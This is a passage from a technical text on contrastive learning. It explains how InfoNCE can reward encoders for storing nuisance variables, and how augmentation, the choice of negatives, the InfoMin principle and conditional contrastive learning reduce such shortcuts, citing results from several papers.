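InfoNCE rewards an encoder for storing a nuisance as long as the positive shares it with the anchor and most negatives do not. A designer can remove this reward by choosing negatives that also share the nuisance, such as within-trajectory negatives, or by changing the nuisance between the anchor and the positive, so that the positive resembles the anchor in this respect no more than a random negative does. Augmentation usually works in the second way. It turns a persistent nuisance into a private one, which an optimal encoder discards under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

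If a designer repaints the wallpaper at random in every target frame of the lamp example, the lowest possible losses are the same as when all the negatives came from the same video, so only storing the lamp reduces the loss.

However, the designer has to repaint most of the targets. If the designer repaints only half, a matching wallpaper still makes a candidate about 512 times more likely, and the context and target share 4.0 bits through the wallpaper. Repainting nine targets in ten reduces this to 0.54 bits, about as much as they share through the lamp.

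### Colour distortion and patch augmentation

Chen and colleagues suspected that SimCLR matched crops by their colours, so they varied how strongly the augmentation distorted colour. They gave the same distortions to a network trained with labels. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet:

| Strength of colour distortion | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 59.6 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
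| Trained with labels | 77.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 75.7 |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR and slightly harmed the classifier, so a general benefit from more varied images can't explain the gain. The shortcut explanation fits better, since a classifier benefits from colour only when it helps to predict the class. Even the weakest setting distorts colour a little, but the later trial by Li and colleagues removed the distortion, and SimCLR scored 22 points lower without it.

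*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version of the method for images, which augments patches to disrupt cues that continue from one patch to the next, such as straight lines and chromatic aberration. The original version only shifted the patches slightly. The new one also deleted two of the three colour channels in each patch at random, which raised accuracy by 3 points. Chromatic aberration is a mismatch between colour channels, so a patch with one channel can't show it. Random rotations, shears, elastic deformations and colour changes added 4.5 points.

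"Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding" augments each patch separately. A colour shift applied to the whole photograph would be the same in the context and the target, so the model could use it as a new cue for matching them. Linear classification accuracy on ImageNet rose from 48.7% to 71.5% in total, but most of the gain came from other changes, such as a larger network and predictions in four directions instead of one.

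Augmenting images can't remove a cue that the network itself creates. Batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch. Hénaff and colleagues found that it harmed their large models and suspected that the averages let information pass between patches, so they used a form of normalisation that doesn't mix examples. In SimCLR, both views of a photograph are on the same processor, so the network could use averages computed separately on each processor to help identify the positive. Chen and colleagues therefore computed the averages over all processors.

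### The InfoMin principle

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, turned this practice into a general rule, the InfoMin principle. Good views share the information that the task needs and as little else as possible. For an image x with label y, the best views v₁ and v₂ solve

minimise I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Under the constraint, each view must contain all the information about the label that the whole image contains. The views must then share at least I(x; y) bits. They share exactly that much if, once the label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. If they share less, the encoder misses part of what the task needs, and if they share more, it also stores nuisance variables. This argument applies to a minimal sufficient encoder, which keeps everything the views share and as little else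 as possible.

If the principle holds, accuracy should rise and then fall as views share more information. Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of 64-pixel patches from large photographs, varying the distance between them, and estimating the shared information from the InfoNCE bound. On two object datasets, accuracy was highest at an offset of 128 pixels in each direction and lower for nearer and more distant patches. Accuracy also peaked when they varied the strength of colour distortion and the minimum crop size on ImageNet. When they split images into colour channels, however, accuracy rose steadily as the channels shared less information, so they saw only half of the predicted curve.

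A further test shows that the amount of information two views share isn't enough to predict accuracy, because equal amounts can differ in usefulness. One view was a blurred image and the other was the fine detail that the blur had removed. The estimated shared information was greatest at a blur width of 0.7. Less blur reduced both shared information and accuracy. More blur also reduced shared information, but accuracy improved until it peaked at a width of 1.0.

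Their clearest experiment controlled which features the views shared. The first view was ten frames of a digit moving over a fixed photograph. The second was a later frame in which they kept some features and randomly replaced the others. They then trained linear predictors on the frozen encoder. Guessing gives an error of about 90% for both the digit and the background object.

| Features shared by the views | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
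|---|---|---|---|
| Background, digit and position | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Background and digit | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit only | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position only | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Trained with labels | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

When the views shared the background, the encoder captured almost nothing about the digit. Replacing the background cut the digit error from 88.8% to 14.5%, so the shared background, a nuisance variable here, had caused the encoder to lose the digit. But the error for position hardly improved until Tian and colleagues also replaced the digit, which the encoder had been using as another shortcut. They could make these replacements because they had built the images from separate parts, which is seldom possible with real photographs.

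Combining several strong augmentations gave an ImageNet accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same type of network. This shows that further augmentation could still help, but it does not show that the improvement came from removing nuisance variables.

### Features that augmentation discards

An augmentation that removes a nuisance for one task may remove information that another needs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* by adding random rotation to MoCo's augmentations. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying which of four ways a photograph was turned fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy on object classes fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

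Giving both views the same random rotation barely improved accuracy on orientation, which was 45.5%. The pair now shared an orientation that many negatives lacked, but this provided at most about 1.8 bits of information because half of the photographs stayed upright. An encoder that can already pick out the right photograph among 16,384 negatives gains little from also encoding orientation.

SimCLR limits this kind of information loss by discarding its projection head after training. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained with rotation among the augmentations. A small network predicted the rotation with 25.6% accuracy from the head's output, where chance is 25%, and with 67.6% accuracy from the layer before the head. The contrastive loss had removed much less orientation information from that earlier layer, which users keep, than from the head's output.

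Xiao and colleagues proposed leave-one-out contrastive learning to preserve such features. One encoder feeds several projection heads, each with its own loss. For the head that should stay sensitive to colour, the positive is a view with the same colour shift as the anchor but a different rotation. The negatives include other views of the same photograph with different colour shifts. Only colour distinguishes the positive from these negatives, so this head's loss rewards encoding colour. The version designed to stay sensitive to rotation reached 65.2% accuracy in classifying orientation and 80.2% in classifying objects.

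The evidence for colour is less direct. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 42.9% when Xiao and colleagues added the colour-sensitive head's features to the invariant ones. But adding texture-sensitive features gave 43.0% and rotation-sensitive ones 41.4%, so part of each gain may come simply from a longer vector. A fairer baseline, a version of MoCo with multiple heads that all learned to ignore the augmentations, reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for the method with all its heads. The texture-sensitive features, which helped on iNaturalist, lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs from 48.0% to 44.1%.

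*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music. It applies augmentations at random and records which ones each sample received. To keep the information that one augmentation would remove, it treats a pair as positive only if neither sample received that augmentation.

More generally, views can share too little. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, express the loss as

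I(v₁; T) = I(z; T) + I(v₁; T | v₂)

Here T is the information a later task needs, and z is the minimal sufficient representation of the first view. The last term is the task information in the first view that the second view doesn't contain. If z holds only information shared by both views, it lacks this part.

That assumption holds for a colour that augmentation redraws completely, but not for the lamp, which keeps its state nine times in ten. The two frames share only 0.53 bits through the lamp, yet an encoder can't store just that part. To keep everything the context reveals about the target's lamp, it has to store the current state, which is a full bit. The equation would wrongly predict that the encoder loses 0.47 bits about the current state.

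To recover information that the views don't share, Wang and colleagues also trained SimCLR to reconstruct its input. When they trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 85.8%, but it rose from 42.8% to 54.2% on a flower dataset and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. Giving reconstruction too much weight lowered accuracy, which they attribute to added noise. When they trained on ImageNet, the flower gain shrank to one point, from 93.5% to 94.5%. Adding reconstruction to a network trained with CIFAR-10 labels also improved accuracy on flowers, so training too narrowly for one task isn't specific to contrastive learning.

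Rusak and colleagues found that an encoder can keep more information about what augmentations change but classify objects less accurately. They tested AnInfoNCE, their version of InfoNCE with a trainable weight for each dimension. On ImageNet, it raised average accuracy at identifying the augmentations from 74.4% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on object classes from 68.2% to 59.0%. The drop in object accuracy was much smaller on CIFAR-10.

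The new loss probably made the classes harder for a linear probe to separate or lost part of the information about them. A benefit from discarding some information is a less likely explanation. A linear probe with plenty of labels can ignore features it doesn't need, so extra information shouldn't by itself lower the score by nine points.

Rusak and colleagues tested AnInfoNCE on computer-generated images of seven types of object, for which they knew all ten underlying factors. With the usual augmentations, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the factors but lowered class accuracy from 100% to 84%. They blame this drop on the way augmentations produce views. When they instead created positives by changing the factors directly, as their theory assumes, class accuracy stayed at 100% and the R² for the factors, using a nonlinear predictor, rose from 0.24 to 0.94, so keeping more information doesn't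 have to reduce accuracy.

The trade-off also disappeared on these images when they used one augmentation at a time. With colour distortion alone, AnInfoNCE raised class accuracy from 90% to 98%. This isn't practical for photographs, because training with colour distortion alone cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%. They suspect that combining augmentations changes the factors in ways that one weight per dimension can't describe.

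### Negatives with the same attribute

A designer sometimes knows the value of a nuisance variable but can't alter it. For example, changing the voice in a recording without affecting the speech is hard, but the dataset may list the speaker. In *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) draw the positive and all the negatives from data with the same value of such an attribute. The loss then bounds I(X; Y | Z), the information that two representations X and Y share when the attribute Z is known. The scoring function also takes Z as an input, although a simpler version omits it.

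They tested this on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that van den Oord and colleagues had used, with these accuracies (%):

| Source of the negatives | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Different sequences | 63.6 | 93.4 |
| Same speaker | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Same sequence | 64.5 | 71.6 |

The speaker column, which the earlier comparison lacked, shows that the encoder stored less information about the voice, or stored it in a form that was harder to extract. Much of that information remained, given that there were 251 speakers to tell apart. Phone accuracy rose by less than a point, so in this model information about the voice had displaced little information about the speech sounds. Taking negatives from the same sequence worked as well as using speaker labels, and it requires only knowing where each recording begins and ends.

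Conditioning had a larger effect on a mixture of three image datasets. Training SimCLR on all three instead of Tiny ImageNet alone lowered its Tiny ImageNet accuracy from 53.4% to 50.4%. When Tsai and colleagues drew the images for each comparison from a single dataset, accuracy rose to 57.5%. Knowing which dataset an image came from provides only about 1.5 bits of information, so removing that cue may not explain the whole gain. Negatives from the same dataset are probably also harder to distinguish in other ways.

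Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear which variable to condition on, and that a wrong choice can harm the representation. Removing an attribute that is useful for the later task may reduce accuracy.

In *Robust Nasality Representation Learning for Cleft Palate-Related Velopharyngeal Dysfunction Screening*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect a speech disorder that lets too much air through the nose. A model trained on clinic recordings may learn to recognize the microphone or the room instead. They therefore first trained an encoder on ordinary speech to distinguish vowels that sit between nasal consonants from vowels that sit between other consonants. Each comparison used only instances of the same vowel, so identifying the vowel didn't help the encoder.

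They also paired clips from the same speaker. This alone would reward encoding the speaker's voice, because the negatives could come from other speakers. But the loss also counted clips from other speakers as positives if they had the same vowel and label, which counteracts that reward.

On recordings from the internet, the finished system was 69.5% accurate, compared with 64.1% for the best alternative, a set of standard hand-designed sound features. It had classified every recording correctly in the clinic test, so much of the problem with recording conditions remained. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing, since the encoder had also been trained on nasality labels. Building the pairs required speaker identities and the timing of every speech sound.

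### What the designer has to know

All these remedies rely on information that the loss doesn't contain. Colour distortion is based on the assumption that an object usually remains the same object when its colours change. Hénaff and colleagues acknowledge that their augmentations build in assumptions about which changes preserve an image's content. Conditional contrastive learning requires the value of the unwanted attribute, and the InfoMin principle is defined in terms of the label.

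Tian and colleagues tried to find good views without that knowledge. They trained a network to convert each pixel's colour into three new channels, then used one channel as the first view and the other two as the second. They trained this network to reduce the information that the views shared, and two encoders to find as much of it as possible. The results varied considerably between runs, and the views often shared too little. With images in a colour space that separates brightness from colour, the learned views gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the original channels. When the network was also trained on 5,000 labelled images, the learned views gave 87.0%.

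Leave-one-out contrastive learning doesn't require the designer to know which features a later task will need. The designer still has to specify the augmentations, and the method can separate only the features that those augmentations change. If none of them alters the background, both views in every positive pair share it, and no head learns to ignore it.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 need less prior knowledge but still require some. Lepage and Dehak selected positive pairs from different recordings without speaker labels, but they had to assume how the vectors would group. MotionJEPA needs no action labels, but its extra training target relies on the assumption that moving content is important.

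The zero-flow encoder is the best counterexample, because it doesn't require anyone to specify which feature is the nuisance. However, it preserved the signal without removing the nuisance, and it did worse than SimCLR on clean photographs. Implicit feature modification doesn't require the nuisance to be specified either, but its benefit varied between datasets.

No method can determine from unlabelled data alone which features a given user will want to discard. Suppose one person wants to know whether a lamp is on and another wants to catalogue wallpapers. Both have the same videos, so a method that uses only the videos must give them the same encoder. If that encoder discards either feature, it fails one of them. If it stores both, each person can use labels to train a probe for the feature they need.
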